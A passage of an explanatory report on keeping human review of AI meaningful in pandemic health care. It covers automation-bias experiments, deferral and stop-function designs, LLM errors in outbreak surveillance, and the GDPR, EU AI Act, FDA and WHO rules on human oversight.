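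Giving a precise time and address could reveal who the patient was, but a street or the name of a beach would often be enough to recognise a mistake. The State Comptroller recommended that the ministry reword the messages to reflect the location findings more precisely.

Whether an appeal should suspend a measure again depends on the measure's purpose. Suspending a quarantine order as soon as someone objects would free infected people along with the others, so Israel's rule that people stay at home for up to 24 hours while they wait for a decision is defensible, but not if nobody answers the hotline. After two days without a decision, someone with a good case has lost a seventh of the quarantine period, and the order should lapse unless the ministry has specific evidence against them. A fine can always wait for the outcome of an appeal, because delaying payment doesn't spread the virus.

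A system that relies on phones must also provide for people who lack a suitable one. Poland exempted people with impaired vision and anyone who declared that they had no device that could run the app. They could declare this by phone, online or on a paper form for the police, and faced prosecution for a false declaration. Moscow fined people who failed to install its app. In China, older people without smartphones had trouble passing checkpoints. In November 2020 the State Council, the national government, told local authorities not to make health codes the only proof they accepted.

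Voluntary systems have the same problem. Israel's contact-tracing app, Shield, was less intrusive than the Shin Bet's tracking, but the State Comptroller noted that about 500,000 phones in the country were "kosher" devices. Ultra-Orthodox Jews use these phones mainly for calls, and the phones cannot run internet-based apps. Their owners needed an interviewer to call them, preferably one who knew their community.

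Even people with a phone may suffer if the authority has the wrong number for them. The comptroller wanted everyone who carried out COVID-19 tests to record the number the patient had used during the previous 14 days. Otherwise the Shin Bet could trace the movements of someone else's phone and send the wrong people into quarantine.

Appeals can also reveal faults that affect people who never complained. The comptroller recommended that the Shin Bet use appeals to find out whether its location tools had misidentified contacts. Moscow applied this idea to a limited extent when it cancelled all 468 fines for night-time requests as a group. If the app recorded failed uploads, the city could have cancelled the fines for those too, without making each patient prove that the camera had frozen.

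## Which designs keep human judgement active?

An appeal corrects a mistake only after it has affected someone, so it is better for a reviewer to catch it first. Telling reviewers to pay attention does little. Designers have proposed changing when reviewers see the AI's output, how it is presented, and which and how many cases they receive. Most of these measures take extra time, and some reduce automation bias only by making people more sceptical in general.

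### Judging first, seeing the advice second

A hospital can set its software to show the AI's result only after the doctor has recorded her own reading. The result then cannot steer her attention while she makes that reading. But she may cling to her first answer, as many doctors in the Turkish pneumothorax study seem to have done.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had nineteen veterinary radiologists read animals' X-rays with an AI tool, seeing its results either from the start or only after entering a provisional answer. When they answered first, the radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not lengthen the task, which surprised the researchers.

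Answering first therefore made the radiologists less likely to follow the software, but no better at telling when it was wrong. This probably does more good than harm early in a pandemic, when the software has learned from few cases and is often wrong. With well-tested software, it could cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

A hospital gains more from independent readings if it acts on the disagreements. Suppose that a doctor misreads 10 per cent of 1,000 scans, that the software misreads 14 per cent, and that their errors are unrelated:

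both wrong = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.14 = 14

only one wrong = (100 − 14) + (140 − 14) = 212

If a second doctor reads the 212 disputed scans and is right about 90 per cent of them, about 21 errors remain. Adding the 14 scans that the first doctor and the software both misread gives about 35 errors, compared with 100 for the first doctor alone. At two minutes a scan, the second reading adds about seven hours to the 33 hours for the first. The real benefit would be smaller, because a faint pneumonia is hard for both the doctor and the software to detect. It would shrink further if the first doctor saw the software's label before reading the scan and adopted some of its errors, because those scans would not be disputed and so would not go to the second doctor.

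The software can also check work that a person has already done. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* describes a test of how well eight language models detect errors in radiology reports. A doctor who writes her report before the software checks it has to interpret the images herself, though she may still accept a bad correction.

### Prompts that make people think

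Doctors who see the advice straight away may develop a general habit of following or ignoring it instead of considering each case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that interrupt this habit, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at meals and chose how to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. There were three cognitive forcing designs:

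- The participant decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change the answer.
- The suggestion appeared only after a delay.
- The suggestion appeared only if the participant asked for it.

Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so these designs may be least helpful to the reviewers who need them most.

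This evidence comes from a laboratory task about food, and the participants had no patients waiting. On a ward, a 15-second delay wastes no time if the doctor uses it to study the image. But if she just waits for a button to light up, she loses an hour over a day of 240 scans and will probably ask the hospital to remove the delay.

### Explanations, boxes and records

Explanations should help a doctor recognise when the software has relied on something irrelevant, but heatmaps did not reliably do this in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a review of 134 studies, treats explanations as a support for oversight that do not by themselves give people meaningful control.

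A box around a suspicious area gives less information than an explanation, because it shows the doctor where to look but not why. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether boxes help when the AI is wrong, and whether it matters that the AI's result stays in the patient's file, where a lawyer might later find that the radiologist had disagreed with it.

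Six radiologists with one to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions between September 2020 and January 2022. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were testing different AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results themselves and used the same ones each time, 78 correct and 12 wrong. Eight of the wrong results marked a healthy patient as "abnormal", and four marked a patient with cancer as "normal".

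In one session the radiologists heard that the AI's results would stay in the file, and in another that they would not. In the last session the results would stay in the file, and a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal". One radiologist partly saw through the deception, so the analysis covers the other five. The table shows their errors on the 12 X-rays with a wrong result:

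| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | Unneeded CT scans when the AI result was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Working alone, the radiologists recognised nearly all of the four cancers. They missed up to a third when the AI wrongly labelled them normal, but were more accurate with the AI than alone when it was right.

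Deleting the AI's result reduced the rate of unneeded CT scans from 86.0 to 80.5 per cent (*p* = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when disagreement would be on record. But even with deletion, the rate of unneeded scans was about 29 percentage points higher than without AI, so deletion removed only about a sixth of the increase. The difference in missed cancers between keeping and deleting the result could have been due to chance.

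The box reduced missed cancers from 33.0 to 20.7 per cent (*p* = 0.04), even though the four cancers in question had no box. The researchers' explanation is that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for images without one. Practice could also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last. According to the article's summary, the box also reduced false alarms, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19).

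The study is small. Each figure for missed cancers rests on 20 readings, from five radiologists who each read four X-rays. The radiologists knew that no real patient or lawsuit depended on their answers, which probably weakened the effect of the record. They also often read the images on days without clinical work, so they were less tired than they would have been on a ward.

A hospital can hardly delete the AI's results, because an investigator may later need them to find out who or what caused an error. It could keep them in a separate audit log, along with the doctor's first reading and her reason for any change. The log would then document agreement with the AI as fully as disagreement. Nobody in this study tested such a log, and it would add a few seconds per scan.

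Markings have also helped in real care, as the Timișoara trial of software that coloured the affected parts of the lung showed.

### Passing the doubtful cases to a person

Under deferral, the system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a doctor. She has fewer cases to read, so she can spend more time on each, and she cannot wrongly overrule the system on cases it decided correctly.

Researchers at Google developed a deferral system called CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic model and doesn't analyse the image itself. It learns its rule roughly as follows:

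1. The hospital collects past cases with the model's confidence score, the clinicians' reading and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. For each range of scores, CoDoC compares how accurate the model and the clinicians were.
3. Where the model did better, CoDoC will accept its answer in future. Where the clinicians did better, it will defer to them.
4. When a new patient arrives, the model produces a score, and CoDoC uses the rule to choose between the model's answer and a clinician's reading.

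An invented example with 1,000 scans shows why this can be better than relying on either alone:

| Model's score | Scans | Model's errors | Doctor's errors | Who decides | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 500 | 5 | 20 | Model | 5 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 300 | 75 | 36 | Doctor | 36 |
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 6 | 16 | Model | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 86 | 72 | | 47 |

The doctor reads only 300 scans instead of 1,000, and the number of errors falls from 72 to 47.

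On past data from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, while missing the same share of cancers. It would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent with three of five commercial AI models, so deferral does not help equally with every model. Both tests used existing records, and no patient's care depended on the rule.

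The rule can fail when a new disease appears. A score of 0.05 means that the image resembles those of healthy patients in the training data, which does not rule out a disease missing from those data. In the example, suppose that 100 more patients arrive with a new pneumonia whose faint shadows the model scores below 0.1. The rule accepts the model's answer for all of them, so the errors rise from 47 to 147. A doctor might have recognised 60 of the 100, but she never sees their scans because the system sends her only those with uncertain scores.

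Language models can also give confident answers about unfamiliar things. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about invented microbes and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". In 33.6 per cent of the answers, the models treated the microbe as real. The share ranged from 0.5 to 92 per cent across models, so a hospital has to test the model it plans to use.

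Some precautions are cheap. The system can defer every patient with a fever or a known exposure, whatever the score, and a doctor can read a random sample of the scans that the model has cleared. In the example there are now 600 scans with low scores, and a doctor would recognise the new disease in 60 of them. If she reads 30 at random, which takes an hour, the chance that she finds at least one is

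1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

However, the hospital needs new cases with a confirmed diagnosis to correct the deferral rule, and these are scarce in the first weeks of a pandemic. Until it has them, it should suspend deferral, as it should the autonomous reporting of normal X-rays.

Some clinical evidence supports a cautious version of this idea. In the large Swedish breast-screening trial, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. A person still read every image, so the trial supports using AI to distribute radiologists' attention, but not leaving the software to handle alone the cases it scores with high confidence.

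### Autonomy that can go up or down, and a way to stop

A hospital may want its software to act more independently in a quiet month than in the first weeks of an epidemic. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, propose variable autonomy, an idea from robotics. The people in charge can shift a system anywhere between full human operation and full autonomy, or take control of only some of its parts. This addresses the weakness of a fixed arrangement, which may require people to approve every output unnecessarily, or let the system run without intervention when conditions have changed.

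For lung software, the levels might look like this:

- In ordinary times, it reports clearly normal images by itself.
- When a new lung disease appears, it only sorts the queue, and a doctor reads every image.
- If a random sample shows that even the sorting delays infected patients, the hospital switches it off.

Deciding when to switch between levels of autonomy is hard. In a surge, managers will want the software to do more because staff are short, but the software may have become less reliable. The hospital should choose the conditions for each level in advance, such as an error rate in the weekly sample, and let someone who is not responsible for clearing the queue apply them. Methnani and colleagues also warn that people who have been out of the loop may be poorly prepared to take over, so regular sessions without the software would help keep them in practice. The case for variable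 autonomy in hospitals rests on argument rather than trials.

A stop function is useful only if it is clear who may use it without asking for permission, what replaces the system, and what happens to decisions the system has already made. For example, Moscow could have stopped its quarantine app from requesting selfies at night, but this would not have cancelled the fines people had already received.

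Stopping the software requires staff to take over its work. In the earlier example of a surge, autonomous software cleared 210 of 1,000 chest X-rays. If a doctor stops it, radiologists have to read those 210 images as well, which takes seven hours at two minutes each. If a hospital doesn't have those seven hours, its doctors will be afraid to stop the software. Hospitals should check whether they have the time by running a drill on an ordinary day, before an epidemic.

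### Planted errors

Planted test cases can show whether reviewers stay alert after a hospital adopts an AI system, which a trial before adoption cannot. The hospital takes old scans with known diagnoses, pairs each with a deliberately wrong AI output, and mixes them into the reviewer's normal work. It then counts how many of the errors she corrects. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

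Suppose a doctor reads 240 scans a day and 1 per cent of them are planted tests. After 20 working days she has read 48 planted scans, which have taken her about an hour and a half in total. If she has corrected 70 per cent of them, her true rate is probably within about 13 percentage points of that figure. A department of ten doctors would collect 48 results in two days. That is fast enough to notice that a surge is affecting their work, but each doctor would have too few results to be judged individually.

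The hospital should also plant correct outputs that look surprising, because if every planted case is an error, a doctor who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Planted scans must never enter a real patient's file or delay an urgent case. The hospital should tell doctors that it plants cases, even if it doesn't say which ones, because secret tests could make the reviews seem like a trap. Showing doctors the right answer straight away would help them learn how the software fails.

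Experiments such as those by Bernstein and colleagues show that planted errors can reveal a reviewer's weaknesses within a few sessions, but not that doctors regularly tested this way on a ward get better at catching real errors.

### Limits on caseload, and training

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that focused on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops don't show how many wrong marks each approach would have caught.

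A caseload limit sets the maximum number of cases a reviewer handles per hour. This leaves more time for each case, but some cases may go unreviewed. Three radiologists who each read 30 scans an hour for six hours can review 540 scans a day. If 800 arrive, 260 go without a review that day. Without a limit, the hospital could claim that all 800 had a human review, but each scan would get only about 80 seconds instead of two minutes.

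With a limit, the hospital has to decide openly what happens to the other 260 scans. It could send them to radiologists elsewhere, hold back those of stable patients, or release the software's results with a clear note that nobody has checked them, so that the doctor on the ward knows to rely more on her own examination. The hospital has to set the limit from local measurements, for example by comparing how many planted errors doctors catch at 20, 30 and 40 scans an hour. No general figure from clinical trials seems to exist.

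Training addresses reviewers' lack of knowledge about the system. A 20-hour course did not stop the physicians in Sánchez's review from following bad advice, so a lecture on automation bias is probably not enough. It seems more promising to have reviewers practise on cases the software actually got wrong and then show them the right answers.

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, suggest training moral judgement as well. In their exercises, participants read about an AI application and write down the risk that worries them most and a recommendation. They then take turns reading these aloud in a circle while the others take notes without commenting. Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilot studies in 2024, with a company, academic researchers and students. Such an exercise might help a hospital committee notice that a risk score disadvantages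 some patients, but it is unlikely to help a radiologist spot a faint shadow.

### Outbreak reports as a current test

Language models have brought the same problems to disease surveillance, where analysts collect outbreak news from many sources and languages. In August 2026, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* that, in exploratory research, AI gathered scattered outbreak information faster than people could by hand. The centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

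Health workers are already using AI in the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*, a Romanian report based on Euronews, describes how Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, helped evaluate digitised notes from community health workers. An official at the WHO's regional office for Africa said a situation report now takes an hour instead of a full day. If a full day means eight hours, an analyst could spend two hours checking the report against the original notes and still save five.

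Those two hours may be well spent. *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reports that AI tools also help map cases against conflict areas, where armed groups could endanger contact tracers. A wrong place name could therefore send someone into danger.

Tests of similar systems suggest that such errors are common. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) measured how well a system built on an open language model extracted details of Lassa and Zika outbreaks. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of true details that the system finds. A perfect score is 1. The system scored about 0.75 on locations for both diseases. On numbers of cases and deaths, it scored 0.79 for one disease and 0.93 for the other. These scores cover only outbreaks that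 the system had matched to the human-made records, so they don't count outbreaks it missed.

Language models also make errors when applying formal definitions. In *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 Thinking 70 invented cases and asked whether they met the official American definitions of hospital infections. With an ordinary prompt, it got 15 cases wrong (78.6 per cent accuracy), although the case descriptions were complete and well organised. More detailed prompts improved the result.

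Analysts often receive a list of sources so that they can check a summary. *ARIES* (Wattamwar and Akwafuo, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that search American and WHO data and medical papers, and it presents the displayed sources as keeping a human in the loop. In one configuration, the display contained placeholders such as "Link to WHO reports" instead of links, so an analyst could not have used it to check anything, although the system's logs recorded the pages it had visited. The paper compares configurations by report length and number of sources, neither of which shows whether the reports are true.

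A model can provide working links and still misjudge which sources to believe. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six language models conversations in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the prevalence of a disease. One source sometimes supported its figure with statistics that were mathematically impossible or implausible. When this source stood alone against the others, such statistics increased its influence about 74 per cent as much as valid statistics did.

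The models could often recognise the problem when given the claim by itself. In the disease scenario, five of the six models identified the specific flaw in 75 to 97 per cent of tests. When these five had to combine four sources, doubts about the statistic appeared in their reasoning in only about 1 to 6 per cent of cases, and they usually still endorsed the source.

Telling the models to check the statistics did not solve this. When the instruction made them rely less on false statistics, it also made them rely less on valid ones. A detailed checklist lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the false statistics about twice as much as on the valid ones, but it named the exact flaws, which nobody would know in advance. Newer models may do better.

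An analyst can catch some of these errors with simple arithmetic. In a business scenario from the experiment, a source claimed that 75 per cent of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The width should be about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points,

nearly 60 times as much. Asking the model to examine each source separately may help find such cases, but the models criticised every valid claim too. A warning is therefore useful only if it names a specific flaw that the analyst can verify.

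Language models can also overstate the results of good studies. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that two models drafting updates to a rare lymphoma guideline often described modest effects as "practice-changing". One presented early findings as standard treatment, and the other invented 12 studies. In an epidemic, a similar draft could turn a small uncontrolled study into a recommendation. An analyst who checks only whether the cited paper exists would miss this, so she also has to check what kind of study it was.

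For surveillance, a sensible design is to have analysts judge a sample of reports independently before they see the model's output. In *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease*, two experts separately annotated 20 randomly chosen WHO outbreak reports, settled their differences and only then compared the result with the model's. A fault that affects one report in ten would be absent from a sample this small about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Analysts should also check every report that could trigger a travel warning or an emergency response, because a random sample would probably not include it.

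*The Digital Health Perspectives*, a report from the Joint Research Centre (Consoli, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026), concludes that generative AI does not remove people's ultimate responsibility. Holding analysts responsible is fair only if they can open the original reports and have time to read them.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

The evidence for these measures is uneven, and for several of them it comes from tasks quite unlike a COVID-19 ward.

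| Measure | Best evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Marking findings on the image | Clinical trial in Timișoara, laboratory study by Bernstein and colleagues | More accurate estimates in care, and fewer missed cancers in a small test |
| Using AI scores to assign one or two readers | Swedish screening trial | More cancers found with less reading |
| Leaving confident cases to the AI (CoDoC) | Past patient records | Fewer false positives with some models |
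| Own judgement first | Laboratory | Less agreement with the AI, whether it is right or wrong |
| Prompts that make people think | Laboratory, without doctors | Less acceptance of wrong advice |
| Keeping the AI's result out of the file | Laboratory | Slightly fewer false alarms |
| Planted errors | Laboratory for measuring reviewers, none for improving their work on wards | Reviewers' weaknesses become visible |
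| Variable autonomy, stop function, caseload limits | No clinical or laboratory test of their effect on human review | Plausible arguments only |

Both clinical trials tested software and doctors together, and neither planted errors. Even the measures with the best evidence may therefore work because the software is usually right, rather than because doctors notice when it is wrong. A hospital could test whether a new design helps doctors notice errors by planting some in its normal work before and after introducing the design.

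## What do laws and health authorities require, and what may an emergency suspend?

The main European and American rules on AI sometimes require a person to take part in a decision, and a few of them describe what that person must be able to do. They do not require hospitals to adopt most of the designs that keep reviewers alert, such as planting errors or limiting how many scans a doctor reads per hour.

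### When a person must take part

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. If an EU country automatically fined someone for missing a selfie, the fine would normally count as such a decision.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation only has to contain "suitable measures" to protect people. Recital 71, a non-binding explanatory note, lists human intervention as one of these measures. If the decision relies on health data, the person must have explicitly consented, or a law must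 allow it for reasons of substantial public interest.

A parliament could authorise automatic quarantine orders under Article 22 if the law included safeguards. Courts would have to decide whether a right of appeal was a sufficient safeguard.

Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by adding someone who routinely applies the software's result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who has one minute per scan may have the authority and competence, but if she never looks at the patient's symptoms, her review probably doesn't count as real involvement.

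In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union widened the reach of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA calculated how likely the applicant was to repay. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

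A company that supplies a health ministry with infection-risk scores could be in the same legal position as SCHUFA. If officials quarantine nearly everyone above a certain score, the score may still fall under Article 22 even though officials sign the orders. A court would need to look at how the officials worked, since frequent agreement can also mean that the scores are good. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a loan, and whether it applies to medical scores remains uncertain.

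### What the AI Act expects of the overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides the work of oversight between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
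- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the hospital's duties. Its central requirement is that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities). The hospital must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

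The list in Article 14 comes close to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. But neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a share of errors the overseer must catch. A hospital could appoint a well-trained doctor, give her 480 scans a shift and claim to comply. A regulator might answer that "necessary support" includes time, but the wording is open to dispute. Knowing about automation bias is also weak protection, since even physicians trained to use AI followed bad advice.

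The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of false matches, and their errors were unrelated, 4 per cent would get past both (0.2 × 0.2). The real figure would be higher, because two similar faces are likely to fool both reviewers. EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Governments might be tempted to do so at borders during a pandemic.

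### Which pandemic uses are high-risk, and from when

The Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is for. Medical devices that need an outside body's assessment are high-risk because of the product law that already covers them (Annex I), while other systems are high-risk because they appear on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III). The COVID-19 systems would probably fall into these groups:

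| Use | Probable status | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Reading lung scans | High-risk medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | High-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
| Judging the health risk that arriving travellers pose | High-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
| Recognising faces in a crowd | High-risk use, and mostly banned for live use by police in public places | 2 December 2027 |
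| Checking that a selfie shows the right person | Usually not high-risk | None |
| Searching for drugs, purely as research | Outside the Act | None |
| Fining everyone who misses a photo, by a fixed rule | Not AI as the Act defines it | None |

The Act therefore does not cover some of the harshest enforcement. Its definition of AI requires a system to "infer" from data, and a rule that a programmer writes out in full does not do so. A fine issued by such a rule, as in Moscow, would fall under the GDPR alone. Symptom checkers are a borderline case. Dennstädt and colleagues place symptom checkers on hospital websites in a group whose main duty is to tell users they are dealing with AI. But one that advises a particular patient whether to see a doctor may count as a medical device, which is subject to much stricter rules.

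The dates in the table are new. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues still expected the duties to apply that August, and reported that only 26 per cent of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Other changes, due in December 2026, cover new prohibitions and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

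Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A hospital that buys lung software in 2027 may therefore use it for years without these protections. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I whose products do not have to meet the high-risk rules directly. If a pandemic began in Europe today, doctors would rely mainly on the GDPR, the rules for medical devices and their professional duties.

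### What an emergency may suspend

Emergency routes mostly remove checks that come before a product's use. They differ in how much they leave of the person's role afterwards.

| Route | What it waives | For how long | Is human oversight waived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46 | Completion of the conformity assessment before use | A limited period, with no fixed maximum | No |
| EU medical device law, Article 59 | Completion of the device's conformity assessment | As the national authority decides | No, but this law has no general oversight rule |
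| GDPR, Article 23 | Some individual rights, possibly including Article 22 | As long as is necessary and proportionate | Possibly |
| US emergency use authorisation | Ordinary clearance or approval | Until the authorisation or the declaration behind it ends | Depends on the conditions for each device |

A conformity assessment checks that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Article 46 lets a national authority admit a high-risk system before this assessment is complete for exceptional reasons, including the protection of life and health. RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* still requires the maker to complete the assessment "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies the exception on the grounds that quick access to new technology can be crucial for people's health and safety.

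The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. It must also inform the Commission and the other EU countries, which have 15 days to object. For most of the uses in Annex III, the maker ordinarily does its own assessment. The emergency route can therefore bring more outside scrutiny than the ordinary one, if the authority has people who can judge the system in a few days.

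When there is an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. This protects people from later use of the data, but it cannot undo time already spent in quarantine.

The Act leaves emergency permission for AI in medical devices, such as lung software, to the law on medical devices rather than covering it in Article 46. Article 59 of that law lets a national authority permit a device in the interest of public health or patient safety.

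The GDPR allows a country to restrict people's rights by law for public health, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. In May 2020, Hungary's government suspended the handling of requests under Articles 15 to 22 for data it processed to fight COVID-19. The suspension was to last as long as the state of emergency, which then had no fixed end date. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, responded that a pandemic alone does not justify every kind of restriction, and that a suspension without a clear time limit would leave the rights without substance. Hungary ended the state of emergency in June. By the Board's reasoning, a government could perhaps delay human review of some decisions for a few weeks, but could not suspend it for the duration of a crisis.

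### Emergency authorisation and decision support in the United States

The FDA can authorise a device for emergency use if it is reasonable to believe that the device may be effective, the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. The agency used the same power for hydroxychloroquine. This power does not depend on the general public health emergency, so device authorisations continued after that emergency ended in May 2023.

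Several AI devices entered use this way. In 2020 the FDA authorised a tool from the company Eko for checking COVID-19 patients' electrocardiograms for signs of a weakened heart. It also authorised CLEWICU, which helped intensive-care staff identify patients likely to develop respiratory failure or unstable circulation. CLEWICU obtained ordinary clearance in 2021, so the emergency route let it enter use earlier but did not permanently replace the usual check.

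In March 2021 the FDA authorised the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband whose machine-learning software looked for signs of abnormal blood clotting in people without symptoms. In a hospital study it flagged 98.6 per cent of infected people and cleared 94.5 per cent of uninfected people. If one person in a hundred were infected, about 85 per cent of its alarms would be false. The FDA did not allow the armband to replace a diagnostic test, so a later test could correct its errors.

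The agency took a similar approach to thermal cameras. In April 2020 it said it would not object to the sale of certain cameras without clearance, but recommended that staff measure one person at a time and confirm a high reading with another thermometer. Using cameras to scan crowds, as Chinese stations did, would not have followed this advice. For both products, the FDA accepted weaker evidence about the device but kept a second check on the person. In an emergency, that seems better than giving up both the stronger evidence and the second check.

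Much decision-support software never goes through FDA review. Under a 2016 law, software for health professionals is not a medical device if, among other conditions, it does not analyse images and it lets users independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on them. Software that analyses lung scans fails the first condition. A risk score whose maker keeps the details secret would have trouble meeting the second, and so might one that gives a nurse only seconds to react. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, and it now also chooses not to regulate some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

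The American rule exempts software from review on the assumption that a professional can check its advice, but it does not require anyone to measure whether professionals do. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that many would not. Green makes a similar complaint, that the promise of human review makes weak systems easier to adopt.

### The World Health Organization

The WHO cannot enforce its guidance on AI, but many countries without their own rules look to it. Its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, sets out six principles. The first is autonomy, which means that people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. The guidance proposes a "human warranty", which is broader than asking a doctor to approve each result. Patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system, and regulators set points of human supervision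 before and after it is introduced.

In January 2024 the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which process text, images and other data. The WHO warns that doctors may overlook these models' errors because of automation bias. It also recommends that independent auditors assess models in large-scale use after release and publish the results by users' age, race or disability. Such an audit could find a fault that a single doctor would be unlikely to notice, like the deterioration index's poorer performance for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

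The WHO's 2021 tuberculosis guidelines allow software to replace human readers in screening chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over. Where radiologists are scarce, the X-rays might otherwise go unread. A follow-up laboratory test can correct the software's false alarms, but not its missed cases.

Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that patients in Tanzania and other countries in sub-Saharan Africa often do not learn that software has classified their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. By the count they cite, as of 2024 seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had formal AI regulation. They want patients to know about the software, to be able to obtain a human override and to get an explanation they can understand. The cases they use come from published documents and do not show how often patients would use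 such rights. A clinic without a radiologist would also need someone elsewhere to provide the second reading.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, sets no standard for human review of automated decisions. It deals with matters such as surveillance, research and the sharing of vaccines, and states that it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or other national measures. The agreement can take effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. Even then, each country will still decide whether software may send someone into quarantine.

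### Stanford's vaccine formula

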